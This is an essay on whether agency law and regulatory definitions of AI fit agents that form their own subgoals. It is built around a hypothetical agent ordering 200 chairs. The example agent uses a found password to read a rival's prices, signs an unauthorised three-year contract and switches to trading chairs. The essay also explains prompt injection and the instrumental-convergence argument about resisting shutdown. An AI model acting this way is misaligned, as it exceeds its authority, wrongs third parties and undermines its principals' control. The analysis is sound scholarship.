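# Whether the law of delegated goals fits AI systems that form their own subgoals

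## What it means to delegate a goal, and where subgoals come from

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and act toward a goal through tools such as a web browser or a payment account. A person or company normally supplies the goal, and the software works out the steps, some of which are subgoals that nobody stated. The common law, which judges develop case by case, has detailed rules for what follows when one person delegates work to another and the delegate does something unexpected. Legal scholars disagree about whether those rules also work for AI agents.

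A *delegate* is someone or something that acts on behalf of a person or company, the *principal*. The *assigned goal* is the outcome the principal asked for, and a *subgoal* is an intermediate aim the delegate chooses while working toward it.

It matters who chose an aim, because blame and cost tend to follow the choice. Suppose a shop's AI agent sends a million unwanted emails. If the owner ordered the emails, the owner chose that act. But if the owner asked only for more sales and the agent decided to send the emails, several people can deflect blame. The *user*, who gave the task, never mentioned email. The *deployer*, who put the system into service, may have meant it for something else, and the *developer*, who built it, made a general tool. The people who received the emails are *third parties*, meaning anyone outside the delegation whom the delegate's acts affect, and their complaint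 is the same whoever chose the emails.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) borrows a starker case from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks whether the user has authorised any profitable use of any platform, when the agent must come back for consent, and who is liable if someone gets hurt. Beyond an amount and a deadline, the instruction contains almost nothing that would help answer these questions.

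### An order for 200 chairs

A smaller, invented case makes the individual steps easier to examine. A company tells an AI agent to buy 200 office chairs by Friday for at most $20,000. The list price for 200 chairs is $21,000. Here are five things that the AI agent might do:

1. It opens an account with a supplier.
2. It pays $300 for a membership that takes 10% off the list price. The chairs then cost $18,900, and the total comes to $19,200.
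3. It signs a three-year, $60,000 supply contract to get a lower price.
4. It reads a rival buyer's confidential prices with a password it found.
5. It starts trading chairs for profit.

The company didn't ask for any of these. But it could hardly get its chairs without the account, and the membership leaves it $800 under its limit. The supply contract, the password and the trading are each troubling for different reasons.

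### From a request to a list of steps

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems work. A person gives the system a high-level goal, and the system breaks it into smaller tasks and carries them out by calling tools or other AI agents. It observes the results, updates its plan, and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition, and people check on it far less often than it acts.

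In the chair example, the cycle might start with the AI model receiving the company's request as text and drafting a plan to find suppliers, compare prices, place the order and confirm delivery for Friday. The model then calls a search tool, which returns the supplier's page with a price of $21,000. That price is added to the text the model works from, and the plan no longer fits the company's limit. So the model revises the plan and adds a new aim of saving at least $1,000. The company could not have stated this aim when it gave the order without knowing the supplier's price, because the aim arose from the gap between that price and the company's limit. A later page mentions the membership, and buying one becomes a further subgoal.

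Aims can also enter from outside. Syed and colleagues explain that current AI models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text, so a model may treat words in a web page or an email as an order. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. For example, a hidden line on a supplier's page might lead the AI agent to add an expensive warranty that neither the company nor the developer intended. Aims can also come from training, where a model may learn to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal during training but differs from it in use. Syed and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that sends spam to maximise "email responses".

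### Exact steps, or only a result

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, argued that explaining what it means for software to act "on behalf of" someone requires a theory of delegation, and that a delegate's autonomy depends on the kind of delegation it receives. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, which they wrote a year later, defines a task as a pair (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action produces. Someone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and someone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that leads to it, possibly one the delegator does not know.

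The delegator can specify this pair completely, minimally, or to any degree in between. In *closed* delegation, the delegate only executes. To order chairs this way, the company would name the supplier, the product code, the quantity and the card to charge. In *open* delegation, the company hands over an abstract action or, at the extreme, "just a result", and the delegate has to work out how to achieve it. The chair order is open because the company fixed a number, a date and a ceiling, and left the rest to the delegate.

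In open delegation, the delegate is given only a result to achieve, so it must search for a plan, apply it, and sometimes decide between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat these as further actions that the delegator has delegated too, and they call the delegate's share of the decisions *discretion*. A company that orders a result has therefore delegated the choice of subgoals, even if no one there thought about it. It often has good reason to do so, because the delegate may have local and current knowledge that the company lacks. Even a tightly specified task leaves some openness, because the delegate still has to monitor and adapt its own actions. If that is right, delegation has always involved unstated subgoals, and the fact that an AI agent formed one is not by itself a reason to discard the existing rules.

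Trouble starts when the delegate does more than the principal asked, or something else. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several degrees of help:

- In *over-help*, the delegate goes beyond the request without changing the principal's plan.
- In *critical help*, the delegate achieves the relevant results by a changed plan.
- In *hyper-critical help*, the delegate serves interests that the principal had not considered, and leaves part of the request undone.

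The $60,000 supply contract looks like over-help because the company gets three years of furniture on top of its 200 chairs. It may also involve a change of plan. The contract might be a good bargain, but the company could still object that it upsets plans the AI agent didn't know about, such as a move to a smaller office next year. The company could also object that nobody had permitted the agent to make that kind of commitment, and this objection would stand even if the contract saved money.

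Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish autonomy in carrying out a plan, in making the plan, and in having goals, and they deliberately set aside delegates with goals of their own. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line for current AI agents, between autonomy in means and the stronger condition of autonomy in ends. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1998 theory is therefore a good guide to a subgoal like the membership, which serves the delegated goal, but a poor guide to an AI agent that abandons the order and starts trading chairs.

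*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, cites the 1998 paper and argues that delegation is more than splitting a task into pieces. In its definition, the delegator also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, makes roles and boundaries clear, and sets up ways to establish trust. Castelfranchi had already drawn the same distinction in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*. His basic notion of delegation is broader than the one common in organisations, where the delegator also empowers the delegate and passes on a duty. The DeepMind framework moves towards the organisational notion, which is closer to the legal one.

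To help decide how much freedom to grant, Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish tasks by, among other things, how precisely the delegator states the objective, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether anyone can undo the effects. Irreversible acts, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, need tighter control than a draft does. On that measure, the membership puts $300 at risk and the supply contract $60,000. At the far end of their scale are AI agents that can pursue any number of subgoals without checks or permissions, which they would consider only where suitable safety mechanisms exist. They also want AI agents to stop and question a request that breaks no explicit rule but is ambiguous in its context. An AI agent built that way would ask the company before signing for three years. These are proposals for designing delegation, though, and a court may have to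 deal with an AI agent whose developer followed none of them.

### Why very different goals favour the same subgoals

The subgoals described so far depend on details such as a price list or a discount scheme. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, some subgoals are useful for almost any goal and are therefore likely to recur.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro put the argument forward in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for a 2008 conference that rejects the assumption that an AI system with a harmless goal will itself be harmless. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that only plays chess and selects whichever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, energy and material, which would help it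 play better. Unless its goal also includes some concern for other people, it has no reason to care whom it hurts in the process. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The same argument applies to any goal that more resources would serve, as Omohundro (2016) shows in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* by compressing each drive into a single if-then statement.

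The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. In his example, people have no drive to file tax returns, but most file to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. Gallow, a philosopher who has examined the thesis using decision theory, observes that Bostrom is much less confident about what a superintelligence would want than about the means it would use.

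In the chair order, the AI agent gains resources on a small scale by buying the membership, which costs $300 and saves $2,100. It gains information by reading the rival's prices, and Bostrom also expects agents to value information. Omohundro's later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) lists trading, spying and breaking in as ways to acquire it. The same kind of reasoning leads to both the respectable purchase and the wrongful reading of the rival's prices, even if the company asked for nothing bad.

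Bostrom qualifies his argument in ways that limit what it can prove about a purchasing program. He is mainly discussing a hypothetical superintelligence. An agent may do better not to acquire resources if it can't get them easily or if it faces competitors of similar strength. An AI agent with a Friday deadline, for example, would gain little from acquiring a chair factory. Experiments are needed to show whether the AI models now in use adopt such subgoals. Bostrom also warns that the thesis makes an agent's general direction predictable but leaves its specific actions hard to foresee. That could matter in a lawsuit about foreseeable harm, because a company might well expect its AI agent to look for price information but not to use a stranger's password.

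### Instrumental subgoals and substituted goals

An *instrumental subgoal* is one the delegate pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. A *substituted goal* displaces the assigned goal and does not serve it. The account, the membership, the supply contract and the rival's prices are all instrumental, because the AI agent takes each step to get the 200 chairs within the limit, even if it badly misjudges the cost or the rights of others.

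The trading is harder to classify from the outside. If the AI agent resells a few chairs to raise the missing $1,000 and then places the order, the trading is instrumental. If it trades instead of placing the order, or keeps trading after the chairs arrive, profit has replaced the assigned goal. The purchases and sales might look identical on a bank statement in both cases. In the example, the trading does nothing for the company's order, so it is a substituted goal.

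The size of an act also does not show whether it is instrumental to a given goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, as long as it had nothing better to do and did not have to give up anything it valued. All of this would still be instrumental to its goal of making 32 paperclips. An observer therefore has to work out what an act was for from the plan the system recorded, the timing, or whether the activity stopped once the goal was met. Recorded plans are imperfect evidence because an AI agent's stated reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the act, a problem that Syed and colleagues list among the known failures of such agents.

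Whether a subgoal is instrumental or substituted also doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Reading the rival's prices is instrumental but wrongs somebody, while the chair trading is a substituted goal that might earn the company money.

### Principal, legal agent and third party

The standard summary of the US law of delegation is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the delegate owes the principal loyalty. It arises when one person shows assent that another "shall act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other agrees. A *legal agent* is a person who has accepted this role. Assent on both sides and a right of control are essential. Delegation in Castelfranchi and Falcone's sense can require much less. In its weakest form, the delegator merely counts on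 something the other will do anyway, and the other need not know about the delegation or even have a mind.

Most delegation is for dealing with outsiders. Kleinberger (2011) describes the legal agent as often the principal's "interface" with others. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) separates the inward-looking consequences of agency, the duties that principal and legal agent owe each other, from the outward-looking ones, which concern third parties. In the chair order, the company is the principal, and the supplier and the rival buyer are third parties.

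An AI agent is not a legal agent. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a principal and an agent must each be a person who can hold rights and owe obligations, and that a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. The Restatement's official comment takes the same position, but Kolt points out that it includes the words "at present", and he cites scholars on both sides. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law suits AI agents because it already allows for delegates who have discretion and depart from their instructions. Simon Chesterman replies that the law stops helping where AI systems cause the most difficulty. A principal is not liable when a legal agent exceeds its authority, and if the agent were an AI system, there would be nobody else to hold responsible. Desai and Riedl (2026),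 in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, decline to apply the doctrine directly to software and instead use it as a list of harms that engineers should prevent.

Whichever side is right, anyone judging the AI agent's conduct must decide whether the principal authorised the act, who pays for the harm, and whom the contract binds. For human delegates, the Restatement has separate rules on each question, and the answers can differ. A purchasing clerk who signs the supply contract without permission can still bind the company if the company led the supplier to believe that the clerk could sign. The rival whose prices leaked has no contract with anyone and wants compensation. The clerk would also be liable to the company, because section 8.09 requires legal agents to stay within their authority. Software cannot owe that duty, so a company bound by the AI agent's contract can recover its loss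 only from another person, such as the developer, if at all.

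## What regulators' definitions say about who sets an AI system's objectives

Agency law concerns people who act at another person's request. Laws about AI usually begin by defining an AI system, which determines what they apply to. Some of these definitions include the condition that humans define the system's objectives. In others, the drafters removed the reference to humans.

Both versions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019. The recommendation isn't binding, but lawmakers in Europe and the United States have borrowed its wording.

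### From "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit"

The OECD's 2019 definition described an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the member countries changed this to a system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs. The revision removed both "human-defined" and "a given set", which had suggested that somebody fixed the objectives before the system started work.

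In a post about the change, the OECD explained that an objective is explicit when, for example, a developer programs it directly into the system. An objective can be implicit in rules that a human wrote, and it can also be implicit "when the system is capable of learning new objectives". The OECD's examples include a self-driving system that follows traffic rules without "knowing" that they protect lives, and ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. Karathanasis (2023), in *Defining AI Systems*, credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the new definition. The European Parliament had already used the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" in its June 2023 negotiating position on the EU's AI Act.

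The OECD followed the revision with an explanatory memorandum in March 2024. Its post *What is AI?* (OECD, 2024) sets out the memorandum's main points, including four categories of objective that can overlap:

- *Explicit and human-defined.* The developer encodes the objective, as in many game-playing systems.
- *Implicit in rules and policies.* A driving system has a rule to stop at red lights. Its designer wants to avoid accidents, but that aim appears nowhere in the system.
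- *Implicit in training data.* A language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers may be unaware of some of the objectives it picks up that way.
- *Not fully known in advance.* A recommender system learns what its users want as they use it.

When a developer encodes an objective or writes a rule to serve it, at least one person has that objective in mind, but possibly nobody does when the objective comes from training data.

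When the AI agent in the chair order saw the supplier's price, it formed the aim of saving at least $1,000. None of the four categories describes that aim well. The OECD deals with such aims under the heading of autonomy, where it accepts that some AI systems can "develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems". This would cover both the $1,000 saving and an AI agent that splits up the chair order and tells a second AI agent to compare prices.

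The order for 200 chairs is also hard to classify. The OECD gives a user's prompt as an example of *input*, the material from which a system infers what to do. Its examples of objectives are mostly ones that a developer built in or that training produced. In a dispute about delegation, however, a lawyer would usually want to read the principal's instruction first. The OECD's drafters apparently focused on how developers build systems and said less about the people who give those systems work.

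### What it means to trace an objective to a human

Just before its remark about sub-objectives, the OECD argues that one can always trace objectives, even implicit ones, to the human "who originates the AI system development process".

The OECD's wording could mean that a human started the process that led to the objective, or that a human chose the objective. The wording supports only the first reading, since the person the OECD describes is whoever began developing the system. The claim that a human chooses every objective would contradict the OECD's next sentence, in which systems develop sub-objectives. It would also make it hard to explain how an engineer could fail to know what objectives the training data contain.

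A human surely started the process, but that doesn't help much in a dispute. People at the developer began building the purchasing agent, so the $300 membership, the use of a stranger's password and the chair trading all trace back to them. A court can't use a test that gives the same answer for every act to decide which acts the company should answer for. The test also leads to the developer, whereas the supplier holding a signed $60,000 contract wants to know about the company that ordered the chairs. Similarly, hiring a clerk sets in motion everything the clerk does at work, but a court will still examine the particular act.

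A more useful test would be whether a human chose the goal that the subgoal serves and left the means to the system. This is open delegation as Falcone and Castelfranchi understood it. The test would separate the membership, which serves the order, from the chair trading, which doesn't. The OECD comes close to this idea when it defines autonomy as how much a system can learn or do by itself once humans have delegated autonomy to it, but it does not discuss how far a given delegation extends. The test would still treat the membership and the password alike, because the AI agent used both to get cheaper chairs. Another rule has to cover means that the principal would not have allowed.

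The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition, but wrote that responsibility for harm "ultimately rests with humans" and that each jurisdiction remains free to make its own choices. The first point is a reason not to treat the software as the responsible party. It doesn't help decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user is responsible, since all of them are humans or companies run by humans.

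In February 2026, the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which compares existing definitions of AI agents with the 2023 definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* (2026), a trade-press account, all 18 sources the OECD reviewed mention objectives. The OECD also distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, which includes "independent goal formulation". A thermostat has autonomy in this sense but no agency. The distinction doesn't settle whether an AI agent that decides to buy a membership has formulated a goal independently or has only worked out a step toward a goal it was given.

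The same paper describes four levels of autonomy in action. At the lowest, a system only recommends and a human decides whether to act. At the next three, a system acts once a human approves, acts unless a human stops it, or acts with no human involvement. The levels differ in who can approve or stop an act, not in who thought of it, so the purchasing agent could come up with the membership at any of them. At the lowest level, though, an employee would see the proposal and could turn it down. If the employee accepted it, the company would have little basis for objecting later that the idea came from software.

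The OECD uses the term "agentic AI" only for groups of AI agents that work together. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* (OECD) describes these groups as able to break down tasks and delegate the parts. Software may set most of the objectives inside such a group, even if one person gave the original order.

### Objectives and intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the OECD's newer phrase, "for explicit or implicit objectives". The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how the European Commission reads that phrase. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

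Paragraph 24 defines explicit objectives as clearly stated goals that the developer encodes directly, such as a reward for the system to maximise. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that one can deduce from the system's behaviour or its underlying assumptions. They may arise from training data or "from the interaction of the AI system with its environment". The $1,000 saving arose from such an interaction, with a supplier's web page. The chair trading would also count, because one could deduce from the purchases and sales that the system was seeking profit. An AI agent that abandons its assigned goal therefore remains an AI system under the Act.

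The Commission's account of autonomy leads to the same result. A system has some independence of action if it can produce an output that no human controlled manually or "explicitly and exactly specified". The Commission excludes systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement. Under the AI Act, then, steps that nobody specified are part of what makes software an AI system.

The Act distinguishes a system's objectives from its *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines as the use for which the provider (roughly, the developer) intends the system. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the two may differ in a specific context. In paragraph 25, the Commission describes objectives as internal to the system and the intended purpose as "externally oriented". It gives the example of a company's AI assistant whose objective might be to answer questions about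 a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. Fulfilling that purpose also depends on things outside the software, such as the instructions for use and how the company fits the assistant into its work.

Suppose the provider of the purchasing agent describes its intended purpose as buying office supplies for businesses. The chair trading falls outside that purpose, but the $60,000 supply contract is within it, even though the company never wanted a three-year commitment. Reading the rival's prices is harder to classify, because the provider described a use without listing the permitted ways of carrying it out. Because the provider writes the intended purpose, an AI agent can stay within it and still do something its principal would have refused.

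### The older wording in American law

Congress adopted the 2019 wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* (2021) still defines artificial intelligence as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI adopts this definition by reference.

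State legislatures have used both wordings. New York's law on AI companions, which Counsel Stack publishes as *§ 1700. Definitions*, repeats the federal wording almost exactly. California's general definition of AI uses the newer phrase, as Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* shows, and so does Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, omitted any wording about where the objectives come from in its 2023 risk management framework, as Osmond and Jego (2026) show in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of how official bodies define AI agents.

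| Text | Words about objectives | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | International recommendation |
| 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3) | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | US federal statute |
| New York, § 1700 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | State statute on AI companions |
| NIST, 2023 | "for a given set of objectives" | US voluntary framework |
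| OECD, 2023 | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | International recommendation |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | EU regulation |
| Colorado AI Act | "for any explicit or implicit objective" | State statute |
| California, AB 2885 | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | State statute |

In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook edited by Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), Nathan Walker argues that the federal definition of AI is out of date. Walker sees the appeal of its emphasis on human-defined objectives, which keeps human responsibility in view, but says it fails to account for AI agents, which developers increasingly design "to define their own intentions and operate semi-independently". If Walker is right, a company might argue that its AI agent doesn't meet the statutory definition of artificial intelligence because the agent chose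 some of its own aims.

That argument looks weak for the chair order. The company defined an objective when it asked for the chairs, and the AI agent made its decisions in pursuit of that objective. Under the statute, AI systems use inference "to formulate options for information or action", which fairly describes finding a membership scheme and considering whether to join. The statute does not require a human to define every intermediate aim, so an assigned goal seems to be enough.

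Even an AI agent that drops its assigned goal probably stays within the definition, because the statute covers a system that *can* make decisions for human-defined objectives. The purchasing agent doesn't lose that ability when it starts trading chairs. A narrower reading would also be strange, because the less control people had over a system, the more easily its developer could argue that laws about AI didn't apply to it.

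New York's statute defines an AI companion partly as a system that asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user. So the legislature used the phrase "human-defined objectives" in a law about systems that it expected to act without a prompt. It would be odd if the law stopped applying once a companion developed an aim of its own, such as keeping a lonely user talking all night.

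The hardest case for the older wording is an AI agent that takes instructions only from other AI agents. If the purchasing agent writes a task for a second AI agent, no human has defined the second agent's objective in any ordinary sense. A court could reply that the second agent can still accept tasks from people, or that the two agents together form one system with one human-defined objective. Either reply would keep the second agent within the statute, but the wording alone doesn't establish which is right.

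Walker proposes amending the phrase to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". This would cover the second AI agent without removing people from the definition, but it would set no limit on how indirect the connection may be. A company could argue that the chair trading was an indirect result of its order, or that the two were unconnected, and either would be an argument about the facts.

Margaret Mitchell, writing in the same handbook, objects to the OECD's revision for nearly the opposite reason. She asks what an implicit objective is, and gives the example of a person telling a system to make a sandwich. The system might set itself the implicit objectives of getting the bread out of the refrigerator and cutting it. The person still defined the goal, and in Mitchell's view the new wording hides this by leaving humans out. She worries that it makes AI systems seem to exist apart from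 the people who create them.

Mitchell's example also shows that people use "implicit objective" for two different things. One is a step towards a goal that somebody stated, such as getting the bread. The other, which the OECD finds in training data, is a tendency that a system may bring to every task, even if no one asked for it. A lawyer asking whether a principal authorised an act would probably treat the two differently, although the revised definition uses one word for both.

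The federal definition has modest consequences, because section 9401 defines terms for a national AI programme and has no rules on compensation. New York's definition matters more, because the duties of companies that offer AI companions depend on it. If a company persuaded a court that its AI agent fell outside one of these definitions, it would escape only the duties that depend on that definition, and the rival whose prices leaked could still bring an ordinary lawsuit.

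### Whether a fixed purpose can cover a path made at run time

Osmond and Jego examined eleven regulatory and industry texts and call the AI Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its "foundational flaw". In their account, lawmakers inherited the idea from a time when an AI system took an input and returned an output, so a provider could state what the system was for and test it against that use. An AI agent determines its steps while it runs, so the provider knows the agent's goal but cannot predict or certify the actions it will take to reach it.

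Osmond and Jego make a related complaint about the Act's division between providers and deployers. Suppose a business takes an AI model that someone else released, connects it to software that runs it in a loop, and lets it change a customer database. The business has greatly altered what the system can do, and they argue that the Act has no clear framework for attributing liability for what follows.

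One reply is that a definition sets which systems a law covers and does not assign blame. A traffic code can define "vehicle" without determining who pays after a collision. The European Commission likewise treats the AI Act's definition of an AI system as the key to the Act's scope. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it adds that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", although it calls its thinking about agents preliminary. The OECD's decision to leave liability aside also supports this reply.

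This is a good defence of Article 3(1), but a less convincing one of the intended purpose, which does more than mark the Act's outer boundary. The Act places heavier duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those for use in employment or law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes the intended purpose among the general principles for identifying these systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026), the draft makes the intended purpose decisive. The provider has to assess it before putting the system on the market, and how people actually use the system isn't needed for the classification. The intended purpose therefore affects who must take precautions, even if it doesn't determine who pays for harm.

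The draft answers part of the objection. Arthur Cox reports that the Commission would assess linked AI agents as a whole when their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a task among several agents. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte writes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that, under the draft, a general-purpose system's purpose counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The Commission would look for those exclusions in the instructions, the technical documentation and the marketing. A provider can comply without predicting any particular path, because it only has to decide which areas of use to rule out.

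That still leaves a gap. Suppose a company tells a general office AI agent to have the reception desk staffed by Monday, and the agent begins to rank job applicants. If the provider had left recruitment open, the system would be high-risk under the draft from the start. If the provider had consistently excluded recruitment, the system's intended purpose would not make it high-risk, even though it was ranking applicants. Neither the provider nor the company chose that use. Osmond and Jego have a strong point here, because the subgoal took the system into an area that the provider had excluded.

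Osmond and Jego go too far, however, when they call all of an AI agent's intermediate actions "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer". A developer who can't predict a purchasing agent's exact steps can still expect it to look for discounts. Osmond and Jego themselves say that an AI agent can act only within its standing instructions and the tools it has permission to use. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, has warned that such systems might find new uses for personal data by themselves. Osmond and Jego reply that this could happen only if the developer had failed to restrict access. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent's developer might not foresee that it would use a stranger's password, but could have decided which sites it may log in to.

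They would therefore like regulators to look at permissions, access to data and the design of the loop. Permissions can keep an AI agent away from a rival's files, and a spending limit can block a $60,000 contract. These controls are less effective at restricting the purpose of an action, because a tool that can pay for the company's chairs can also pay for chairs that the agent intends to resell.

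Parts of the AI Act already address these matters without relying on the intended purpose. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating it as posing *systemic risk*. The provider of such a model must manage risks that include its use in AI agents. For high-risk systems, the additional duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. These duties are mostly meant to prevent harm. Compensation for people whom an AI agent has already injured depends on separate liability laws.

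## How agency law decides which unstated steps a delegate may take

Agency law determines whether a company has to honour a contract that a human delegate made for it. It starts from *actual authority*, the power to take actions that a legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants. On the usual view an AI agent isn't a legal agent, so it is easier to begin with a human clerk who receives the same order for 200 chairs and takes the same steps, including agreeing to the $60,000 supply contract. Scholars disagree about how far the answers apply to software.

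### What a clerk may do without asking

That definition of actual authority comes from section 2.01 of the Restatement and depends on what the legal agent believes when it acts. Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), covers acts the principal designated or implied, and those "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". To apply these sections, a court works out what the principal communicated and wanted to achieve, what the legal agent reasonably understood, and what limits applied.

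The Restatement calls the principal's communication a *manifestation*, which can be words or conduct. The company manifested a quantity, a deadline and a ceiling of $20,000. If its finance director privately hoped to avoid a certain supplier but never showed it, that hope does not reduce the clerk's authority.

The principal's objectives can go beyond the words of the order. Section 2.02(3) lets the legal agent infer those objectives from the order's words and from the circumstances in which the agent got the job. The clerk can infer that the company wants its staff to sit comfortably, and that 200 children's chairs would not meet that objective.

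The clerk must actually believe that the company wants the step, and the belief must be reasonable. If the clerk knows that the company attaches a special meaning to some word, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the clerk must read the order as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the clerk's duty of loyalty. The belief is judged as of when the legal agent "determines how to act", so facts that emerge during the job count. A clerk who discovers on Wednesday that the list price is $21,000 may respond to it, even though nobody at the company knew the price on Monday.

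Limits on what a legal agent may do can come from the order itself, the law or later events. The duty to obey in section 8.09 covers only lawful instructions, so the clerk would not have to use a stranger's password even if the company demanded it. Under section 3.09, authority ends when the legal agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. If the clerk hears on Thursday that the company has given up its office, the order no longer authorizes buying chairs.

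Agents commonly pursue unstated subgoals under these rules. Kolt quotes the Restatement's commentary that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". In the casebook's example, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's behalf. Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), in which a recruiter hired workers for a remote chicken-processing plant. A federal court in Texas held that the recruiter's authority to hire workers included authority to deal with their housing and transport.

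But a useful step can still fall outside the delegate's authority. Open Casebook contrasts a mechanic who orders parts to repair a car's brakes with one who opens a laboratory to develop new braking technology. The laboratory might well lead to better brakes, just as extra resources would help with almost any goal. But no reasonable mechanic would think the car's owner had asked for a laboratory. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument shows only that instrumental subgoals are useful, so it doesn't establish that a delegate has authority to pursue them.

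An authorised step also doesn't have to be the best one available. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who gives an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services that charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the employer mentioned urgency and set no price limit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a version in which the employer sets a limit of $100. An assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

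### The account, the membership and the supply contract

The clerk's first step, opening an account with the supplier, is plainly incidental to buying chairs, but the account's terms could include something the clerk has no authority to accept. Open Casebook describes a man who hires a representative to buy rare gaming books. The seller, who bullied the man at school, adds a clause that sends any claims about the bullying to arbitration. The representative has authority to buy the books, but not to give up the man's right to a trial over something unrelated. A court reached a similar result in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), where a tax and estate-planning lawyer had signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form. The clerk can therefore accept a supplier's ordinary terms on payment and returns, but should read the rest. An AI agent that accepts every set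 of terms it is offered could exceed its authority many times a day.

The $300 membership brings the total to $19,200, so it serves the company's objective and stays within its spending ceiling. The clerk would probably have authority to buy it even if another supplier sold the same chairs for $19,000, as long as the clerk had searched with reasonable care. That authority is less certain if the membership renews automatically, because the company wanted one delivery of chairs and a yearly charge doesn't help obtain it.

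The supply contract should count as breaking the limit, even though its $60,000 price is spread over three years at $20,000 a year. A reasonable person would take "at most $20,000" to limit what the company commits itself to pay for this order, and the objective was 200 chairs by Friday. Even if the clerk sincerely thinks the contract is a bargain, that belief must also be reasonable. The result could change if the clerk knew that the company always stated its ceilings as annual budgets, or if the company had just told the clerk to sort out the furniture and use good judgement. Desai and Riedl explain that a principal who grants broad discretion must accept reasonable decisions that it later regrets.

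In doubtful cases a legal agent may have to ask what the principal wants. Kolt notes that asking uses up some of the time that delegation was meant to save. A principal may also leave instructions vague on purpose, expecting a trained delegate to judge better when the time comes. A vague order may therefore give the delegate more freedom, and a court has to look at the relationship to find out whether it did.

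### Contracts that bind the company anyway

The company may have to perform the supply contract even if the clerk had no actual authority to sign it. If the company had told the supplier that this clerk handled all its furniture contracts, the clerk would have *apparent authority*. Under section 2.03, that power arises when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for a principal and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". The supplier needn't know about the $20,000 limit. The clerk's own beliefs don't matter either, so even a clerk who knows that the company would refuse the deal can bind it.

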